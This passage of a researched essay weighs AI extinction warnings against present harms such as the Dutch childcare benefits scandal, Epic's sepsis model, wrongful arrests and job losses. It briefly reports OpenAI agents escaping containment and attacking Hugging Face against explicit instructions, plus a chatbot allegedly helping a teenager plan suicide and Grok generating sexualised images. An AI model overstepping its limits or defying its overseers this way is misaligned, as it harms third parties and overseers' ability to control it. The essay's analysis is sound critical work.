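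The warnings probably help companies most by affecting whom lawmakers listen to. The day after Amodei's September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the technology. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed* also quotes Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who thought the warnings deserved attention but wanted lawmakers to take advice from independent experts and affected communities. Greer's answer seems right, because people who are well placed to warn of a danger can still be a bad choice to write the law against it.

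In *Slippery slop*, Khan goes further and accuses Amodei of proposing that AI companies police themselves. That is a little unfair, because his September essay asked for outside evaluators, and Anthropic's draft bill would give limited power to a government department and a judge. Her description better suits the voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed at the White House that month.

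### Blaming the machine

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. Most people would tell Ford to stop selling the trucks. Newport thinks AI companies have been making this kind of announcement, which he calls "doom trolling".

Seymour makes a related argument about the attack on Hugging Face. As Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI had given its models tools to act online and loosened the safety restrictions to see what they could do. He argues that the programs did what their makers had set them up to do, and that the story of an escape made them look more powerful. Phillips, in Jacobin, describes the same event as defiance, because the agents had explicit instructions to stay off the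 web.

That disagreement matters a good deal for predicting what such systems will do next but much less for assigning blame, because in both accounts OpenAI built the agents, designed the test and failed to contain them.

The computer scientist Talia Ringer warned in a Truthout op-ed against letting companies "launder responsibility for tools they created". Companies have less room to do this in law than in public debate. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, points out that product liability, the duty not to act negligently and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies. Several judges have let such lawsuits past an initial stage. Khan wants state and federal authorities to hold executives accountable for the Hugging Face attack and similar breaches. Public warnings that help a company deflect blame could also hurt it in court, because it may struggle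 to argue that nobody could have foreseen a danger it had predicted.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus makes a separate charge that doesn't depend on anyone's self-interest. He argues that people who said human-level AI was imminent wanted to slow it down but sped it up instead. He says their forecasts gave the leading companies free publicity, made them rich and convinced the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

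Marcus's main example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Amodei refused to let the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suspects that years of hype help explain why Hegseth was so aggressive.

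The charge fits the early history best. Seymour notes in Jacobin that OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of AI in the wrong hands, as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding.

A simpler explanation for the rush of money in the years after ChatGPT is that a great many people wanted the product. Marcus cannot tell how fast the race would have gone without the warnings, and he says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's conduct. His argument also doesn't depend on the warnings being false, since a correct forecast of a powerful and dangerous machine could attract just as many people who want to own it.

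### Who gains when people dismiss the risk?

The same suspicion applies to people who call extinction a fantasy. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, announced donations in 2023 to candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Another mentioned a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign about the benefits of AI. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, because the accusations seem to serve the interests of the companies making them.

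Bender, Hanna and Gebru have much smaller interests at stake, such as a book and a podcast to promote. They share the investors' view that the risk of extinction is a distraction, but disagree with them about almost everything else.

How much should any of these motives change our minds? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a fairly exact answer:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

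If a company's financial motive would lead it to issue the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, the warning shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger in either direction. Concluding that AI must be harmless because Amodei profits from fear is therefore a mistake, and so is taking his word for it.

A warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's own interests, since few people would give it without believing it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign therefore deserves more weight than an essay by an executive who is preparing to sell shares. Even so, his refusal mainly proves that he believed what he said, and people are often wrong about things they sincerely believe.

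Motives stop mattering once outsiders can check the evidence. If independent evaluators could repeat the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, it wouldn't matter whether Altman acted out of fear, greed or both. The evaluators would need to be truly independent, but Anthropic's draft bill would let the companies pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

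## Which present harms do the critics want governments to address?

By a present harm, the critics mean one with identifiable victims, a documented cause and someone responsible for it. Bender and Hanna's list in Scientific American includes wrongful arrests, defamation and the traumatic work of labelling toxic text for low pay. Their article gives no figures, and the evidence for these harms is uneven. Some have led to official findings and compensation. In other cases, everyone agrees that somebody suffered, but some dispute that software was the cause.

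Two of the best-documented cases involve statistical models much simpler than a chatbot.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 percent for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so parents sometimes have to return money. From April 2013 to July 2020, the tax office used an algorithm to decide which claims to inspect, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021).

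Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how this "risk classification model" worked. The tax office built it by comparing correct past claims with incorrect ones. A new claim's risk score was the sum of the points for each risk factor it matched, with weightier factors adding more points. The tax office approved low-scoring claims automatically. When the model selected a claim, the office suspended payments on it and passed it to an official, who couldn't see why its score was high.

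The risk factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen and whether they had a low income. The tax office defended using income by citing a "statistical link" between income and wrongful claims, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021). Even if that link was real, using income directed inspectors towards the families who had received the largest benefits and would have the most to repay. A government analysis in 2022 found that the people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality, according to a document from the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate.

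The rules that applied after selection caused much of the harm. A missing signature or a late payment to the nursery could cost a family all the benefits it had ever received. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the tax office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. The office also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to find fraud. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some parents lost their homes, jobs or marriages.

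The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly for the model's use of nationality. About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the state has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to the government announcement *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000. The average payment is about €40,400, and total payments had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026).

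The scandal's consequences are still unfolding. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), cites a ruling of 25 November 2026 that made the state liable for harm to one victim's children. The authorities had seized the mother's wages, leaving her €1,359 a month out of a gross salary of about €3,718, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The court treated the family as an exceptional case, so other children can't simply rely on the ruling. The scandal also disrupted legitimate enforcement, as the benefits office halted its intensive checks in 2020 and began to restart them only in 2025, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026).

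Amnesty International calls the model a small part of the scandal, alongside harsh laws, rigid officials and ignored warnings. In a letter published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, the government told parliament that staff always made the decision on a claim and also selected claims in other ways. According to a ministry analysis in the same series, officials carried out about 92,000 checks between 2014 and 2019 on claims that the model had selected, but only 26,000 of those claims were for childcare benefit and the rest were for rent benefit. By a rough calculation, the model's selections in those years could account for only about 60 percent of the recognised victims, even if every childcare check had ruined a different family.

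Officials could also discriminate without the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

The number of victims is also in dispute. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* cites reporting in the newspaper NRC that thousands of parents may have received compensation by mistake. In July 2026 the responsible minister, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), conceded that the reports had rightly prompted questions in parliament. This dispute does not excuse the use of a model that scored people on citizenship and whose reasons were hidden from the officials who used it. But even with a better model, the tax office would still have ruined people over a missing signature if its rules had stayed the same.

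Other welfare systems have similar problems. Amnesty International links Australia's Robodebt scheme to false debts issued indiscriminately. According to an Amnesty report described by Fortune (2024), 90 percent of the cases opened because of one Danish algorithm did not involve fraud. But any tool that searches for something rare will raise many false alarms. Whether it is worth using depends on the burden of each alarm and how many real cases it finds.

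### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and longer delays in treatment make death more likely. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model caught 843 cases and missed 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and in 6,128 of them the patient did not have sepsis. The table gives the results per 1,000 stays because some patients were admitted more than once.

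| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 caught | 159 false alarms |
| No alert | 44 missed | 774 correctly left alone |

Only about one in eight hospital stays that triggered an alert involved sepsis. The model's *area under the curve* was 0.63, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without sepsis 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a US government summary, misreports this figure by calling the model "63% effective", although the model detected only a third of sepsis cases.

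Doctors may have caught some of the sepsis cases that the software missed. It's more revealing that the software flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or about 5 per 1,000 stays. Staff therefore faced about 38 stays with alerts for each one in which an alert might have been useful. The study shows that the product performed poorly, but it doesn't identify anyone who died because of it. The people most clearly harmed were overworked staff. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

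Epic's own tests had given better results, partly because the company defined sepsis by billing codes. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

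Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. With the alarm set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the visits flagged by the new version involved sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one. The new version is better, but most of its alarms are still false. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

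The new version's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to 198,494 visits and got noticeably different results. Under the definition that gave the highest precision, the model caught 82 percent of cases at a low alarm threshold, but only 11 percent of the visits it flagged involved sepsis.

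Such software can help. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes TREWS, a system that Johns Hopkins designed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, and cites a multi-hospital trial that found fewer sepsis deaths. The Epic case shows why hospitals should demand an independent test before they switch a system on.

### Selling AI that doesn't work

A false claim about a product harms its buyers even if no accident follows, because they lose money and may give up something that worked better. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue such claims under ordinary consumer law.

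In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. Two months later the FTC accused Evolv, a maker of AI security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons in schools. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which claimed 98 percent accuracy for a tool that identifies AI-written text. The FTC said independent testing had found the tool 53 percent accurate on general content.

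The evidence in the Workado case is unusually clear because the regulator could compare an advertisement with a test result. Many of these cases were settled, however, so no court ruled on their facts. The commission has also narrowed its approach. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, a company it had accused of offering a writing tool that helped customers produce fake reviews, and said the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

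These cases don't cover the hype that bothers critics most. Workado's claim was false when it was made, but an executive who promises superintelligence within a few years is making a forecast, which is much harder to prove deceptive until the predicted date has passed.

### Arrests, chatbots and deepfakes

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches, because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched his licence photo to a blurry image of the thief. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. Investigators had often skipped basic checks, such as looking into an alibi. In each case the software produced a bad lead, but the police treated it as proof. The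 true number is surely higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology.

It is harder to show that software caused the injury in the lawsuits over suicide. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died. The company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he misused the product and had considered suicide long before he used it.

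The chat logs are strong evidence of what the chatbot told him, but neither they nor a settlement can establish whether he would have lived without it.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, and it may have helped others. To find the net effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access to chatbots, and a handful of lawsuits can't provide that comparison. A company can still be negligent in one death even if its product helps people overall.

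The harm from sexual deepfakes, fabricated sexual images of real people, is much less in doubt. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk warned that users who made illegal images would face consequences, and X restricted the feature in mid-January. But the companies were also responsible, because xAI built the tool and X published the images.

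### Data work, weapons and electricity

Companies that train language models pay people to label toxic text so that the models learn to avoid it. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had hired a contractor, Sama, for this work at $12.50 an hour, and that workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading descriptions of sexual abuse and torture. Each company in such a chain can point to another as the employer.

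The most serious allegations concern war. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent 20 seconds on a target and that they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The sources were anonymous and the records are secret, so outsiders can't determine which deaths, if any, resulted from the system's mistakes.

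Electricity use is easier to measure, though attributing it to AI alone is harder. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, but that includes video streaming, email and other uses. The local effects can be much larger. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern US states, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of one annual capacity auction to existing and planned data centres. Households pay part of that cost through their electricity bills, whether or not they use AI.

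### Jobs

The strongest evidence of job losses from AI concerns young workers. Using records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. In their August 2026 update, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. But the update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", doesn't report a general loss of work.

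Other studies found that AI had little or no effect on jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and, in 2025, ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1 percent. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs wasn't changing unusually fast. Both studies predate the most capable AI agents, and an average across all ages could hide a drop among graduates.

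A more direct objection to the Stanford result is that interest rates rose and a pandemic hiring boom ended at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The study compared occupations within the same firm, which rules out explanations that affect all of a firm's jobs equally. It doesn't rule out the possibility that firms hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped. That explanation becomes less convincing each year as the gap widens, though the widening could also reflect a lasting change in what firms want from beginners.

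Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, doubts that AI is replacing many workers. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he argues that firms use AI as an excuse for layoffs they would have made anyway. He points out that Senator Sanders's warning about 97 million lost jobs came from asking ChatGPT which occupations it could replace.

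On productivity, Scherer cites an older experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers by 19 percent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads. Current tools clearly help people write code, but their value to customers is less certain.

Workers can lose out even if the software is poor. Bender and Hanna describe employers who lay off staff and then rehire them at lower pay to correct the machine's output. Employment figures would not show this, because the workers still have jobs.

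### A financial crash

Scherer thinks the larger threat to jobs is a collapse in AI investment. He notes that the eight most valuable American companies, all heavily exposed to AI, make up nearly 40 percent of the S&P 500. Big technology companies were expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before. Tom's Hardware later put the plans of four of them alone at about $725 billion. Loans fund a growing share of this spending, and many fall due within a few years. So even if AI transforms the economy, a crash could follow if the change comes more slowly than lenders expect.

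By the critics' own standard, though, a crash that costs people their pensions is a forecast, not a present harm. Scherer can at least point to earlier investment manias that ended badly, while people who fear extinction have no precedent. But he can't tell from those manias when this crash will come, or whether the companies' fast-growing revenue will arrive in time to prevent it.

### What incident counts leave out

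Campaigners often support their case with totals from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. Stanford's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. Some of that increase may reflect journalists' growing interest in AI. The count is also a poor measure of scale, because a chatbot's embarrassing error can get one entry, the same as the whole Dutch scandal.

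The larger gap is harm that nobody recognises as an incident. A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed has no reason to suspect that an alarm failed, and a jobseeker rarely learns that software rejected her. For years, Dutch parents couldn't have reported the risk model to any database, because the tax office hadn't told them it existed.

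## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics of AI hype argue that attention is limited, so any attention given to extinction is taken from the people whom AI already harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls this the Distraction Argument and applies it to both attention and resources. The argument is hard to test as it stands, because attention can mean public concern, news coverage, the work of researchers and funders, or legislators' time. Talk of extinction could take up a legislative committee's limited time, for example, without making voters worry less about present harms.

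The claim also depends on what would have got the attention otherwise. Talk of extinction could take time from tax policy instead of from biased software, or it could make people more curious about everything else AI does. In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the people who fear extinction, complained that both sides were making confident assertions without looking at evidence. He gathered five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to their organisations, and parallels with environmentalism. He considered each weak on its own, and researchers have since produced better evidence on parts of the question.

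### What the public worries about

The best evidence concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 different participants. The first, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

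The experiments had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present dangers, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The two political scientists had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

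Participants then rated existential risks, present harms (which the researchers call immediate risks) and benefits. In the first study, they rated *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this measure mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about *likelihood* over the next ten years and *impact* if the outcome occurred. In the third, they asked about all three.

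| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale 1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks an effect that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck.

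Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they increased it. The exception was the second study, where concern fell by 0.42, a drop that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce this drop. Judging by that study's p-value, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with its data. But it recruited only Americans, so it can't rule out a drop among British people.

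In the third study, people also started out rating AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential risks, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about the same. This is odd if taken literally, and may mean that people who doubt an event will happen also hesitate to call it terrible.

However, participants saw only five headlines in one sitting. The experiments can't show what years of such headlines do, or whether a reader who is alarmed today will have lost interest in biased software by next spring. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas budgets, news space and parliamentary time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but considers questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention still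 open. Hoes was also more cautious than her paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Narayanan welcomed the study and admitted he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

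Grunewald's search data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. He modelled Google searches since January 2022 and found that rising interest in extinction went with more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, but fewer for copyright. The drop for copyright was about 0.3 standard deviations, comparable to moving from the 50th percentile to the 38th. Searches for "AI ethics" fell very slightly, and for most topics he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. He assumed that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which he acknowledged was unrealistic.

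In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested these on 1,063 Americans in October. In each of 15 questions, people saw four random messages and picked the most compelling and the least compelling, so they had to choose between messages, which a rating scale doesn't require.

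Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also scored highly, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The test has weaknesses. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, and one strange message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Respondents said what would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody checked whether they would do it. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the issue with political action. The fieldwork took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation.

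The researchers also had an interest in the answer. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to help build public demand for AI regulation. They take extinction seriously, but they advise talking about jobs and children because that would win support for rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. Some members of the existential risk community are therefore planning to campaign on present harms, which might surprise critics who suspect that community of drowning them out.

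The evidence refutes the claim that brief exposure to talk of extinction makes the public care much less about present harms, at least among Americans in 2024. Whether repeated exposure has this effect over time remains untested. Researchers could test this by following a group of people for a year, sending some of them regular news about extinction, and periodically asking everyone to divide a fixed sum between charities that work on different problems.

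### What newspapers print

Crowding out is more plausible in the news, where one story can displace another. The news does sometimes cover extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how Coxon's post brought the subject into the mainstream. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme in all three newspapers it studied.

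But extinction hasn't dominated coverage in the periods researchers have studied. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify 12,385 articles that reported harmful effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. An article could fall into several categories.

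Among the American articles, 37.3 percent covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1 percent covered malicious use such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20.2 percent covered discrimination or toxic content. Extinction falls under "system safety, failures and limitations", which accounted for 20 percent. That category also includes unreliable systems, so extinction's own share was probably much smaller. Within the category, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about weak or faulty systems, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and loss of control. In another study, of news from 27 countries, the same researchers gave existential risk its own category, which ranked fifth of six, ahead of environmental risk.

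Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so their figures may not reflect coverage in paywalled newspapers. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) partly fills that gap with a content analysis of three prominent American dailies. It found that their coverage was cautious and stressed current effects over speculative futures.

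The same study found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This suggests that industry promotion may also draw attention away from present harms. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of the British press, led by J. Scott Brennen, in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. If the proportions are still similar, product launches probably displace more reporting on present harms than talk of extinction does.

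None of these studies measures whether talk of extinction displaced coverage of present harms, though. A topic with a small share of coverage could still have taken all of it from one other topic. The figures contradict the strong claim that extinction had taken over the news by 2024, but the narrower claim, that it reduced coverage of present harms, is untested. To test it, researchers could count both kinds of story daily in the same outlets around sudden events such as the extinction statement of May 2023, and check whether reports of present harms fell below their earlier trend. Such work is still scarce. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of articles and social media posts and noted that large-scale research on how people discuss AI "remains relatively small". Its data end in 2024, so they don't cover the period after Coxon resigned.

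### Where researchers and money go

Some critics worry that talk of extinction draws talent away from work on present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that objects to dismissals of extinction risk, cites a 2023 Washington Post article on how elite universities like Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". If able students are choosing between making models fair and making superintelligence obedient, the popularity of the second could leave fewer of them working on the first.

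Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, provide the largest set of figures on AI safety and AI ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, and then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and papers that matched both as mixed.

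| Category | Papers | Authors with at least two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 | 1,233 |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 | 1,003 |
| Mixed | 609 | 2,328 |

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Connections between the two fields depended on a small number of people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

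That second number is less dramatic than it sounds, because most of the concentration comes from the general shape of co-author networks. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 percent still lay on 52.9 percent of the chains. Their method also classed about half of the researchers with two or more papers as mixed. The divide between the fields is real, but many people work with ideas from both.

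The near-equal totals for safety and ethics papers suggest that safety had not wiped out ethics as a research subject by 2025, but they don't settle much else. The sample includes two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness and leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears. A six-year total also doesn't show whether one field grew at the other's expense. The separation between the fields could support either side, because researchers who rarely work across the boundary probably don't often change fields, but newcomers may still pick the more fashionable one.

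Some evidence also suggests that people who worry about extinction have become more interested in nearer dangers. *From paperclips to bombs*, a text analysis of LessWrong, found that discussion shifted towards tangible risks after ChatGPT appeared, and that most writers there discussed risks of both kinds. However, "tangible" is a broad term and may not refer to the harms that Gebru studies.

Hard figures on funding are rarer. Grunewald looked at two foundations that support AI ethics groups, Ford and MacArthur, before and after extinction became a popular subject in spring 2023. In 2021 Ford had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. Its grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $1 million for three years to $1.1 million for two. That November, ten American philanthropies announced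 more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years.

These grants show only that funding didn't collapse immediately. As Grunewald pointed out, foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the change in mood. He also listed only a few organisations, and his 2023 figures for DAIR don't include MacArthur, which had given it $1 million in 2021. His evidence is still useful because it raises the question of which donors are involved. Funding for safety comes at the expense of ethics only if the donor would otherwise have spent the money on ethics, and Ford is unlikely to fund research on superintelligence.

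The early evidence on funding leans against the distraction claim, but what happened after 2023 remains unsettled. The claim about talent is untested. One good test would compare people who narrowly won a fellowship in AI safety with people who narrowly missed one. If those who missed went on to study present harms such as wrongful arrests, the fellowships do take talent from that work. If they went to work for OpenAI, the fellowships take talent from AI companies instead.

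### What legislators make time for

The political version of this argument has the highest stakes because legislators, unlike newspaper readers, can compel a company to change. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that, in early 2023, European politicians negotiating the EU's AI Act were busy with discrimination and deepfakes when industry figures began to warn about losing control of civilisation. It says the warnings made present risks look small and made the companies look like the only people able to handle future ones. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the tacit assumptions behind existential risks from AI, notes that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the Center for AI Safety's warning of extinction.

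These accounts establish that politicians heard the message and that companies would have benefited if politicians had dropped other subjects, but not that politicians did drop them. Some legislators were alert to the danger. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material. The Lords also said that catastrophic risks were less likely but couldn't be ruled out, which suggests that one inquiry can consider both.

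Grunewald thought that American policy in 2023 counted against the distraction claim. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". In the same month, she also warned that playing down existing harms diverts resources and legislative attention. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy.

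The AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and only one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had explained that they were choosing dangers that called for an international meeting, and that existing bodies could deal with bias and misinformation. That is a reasonable way to plan a summit, provided those bodies do deal with them.

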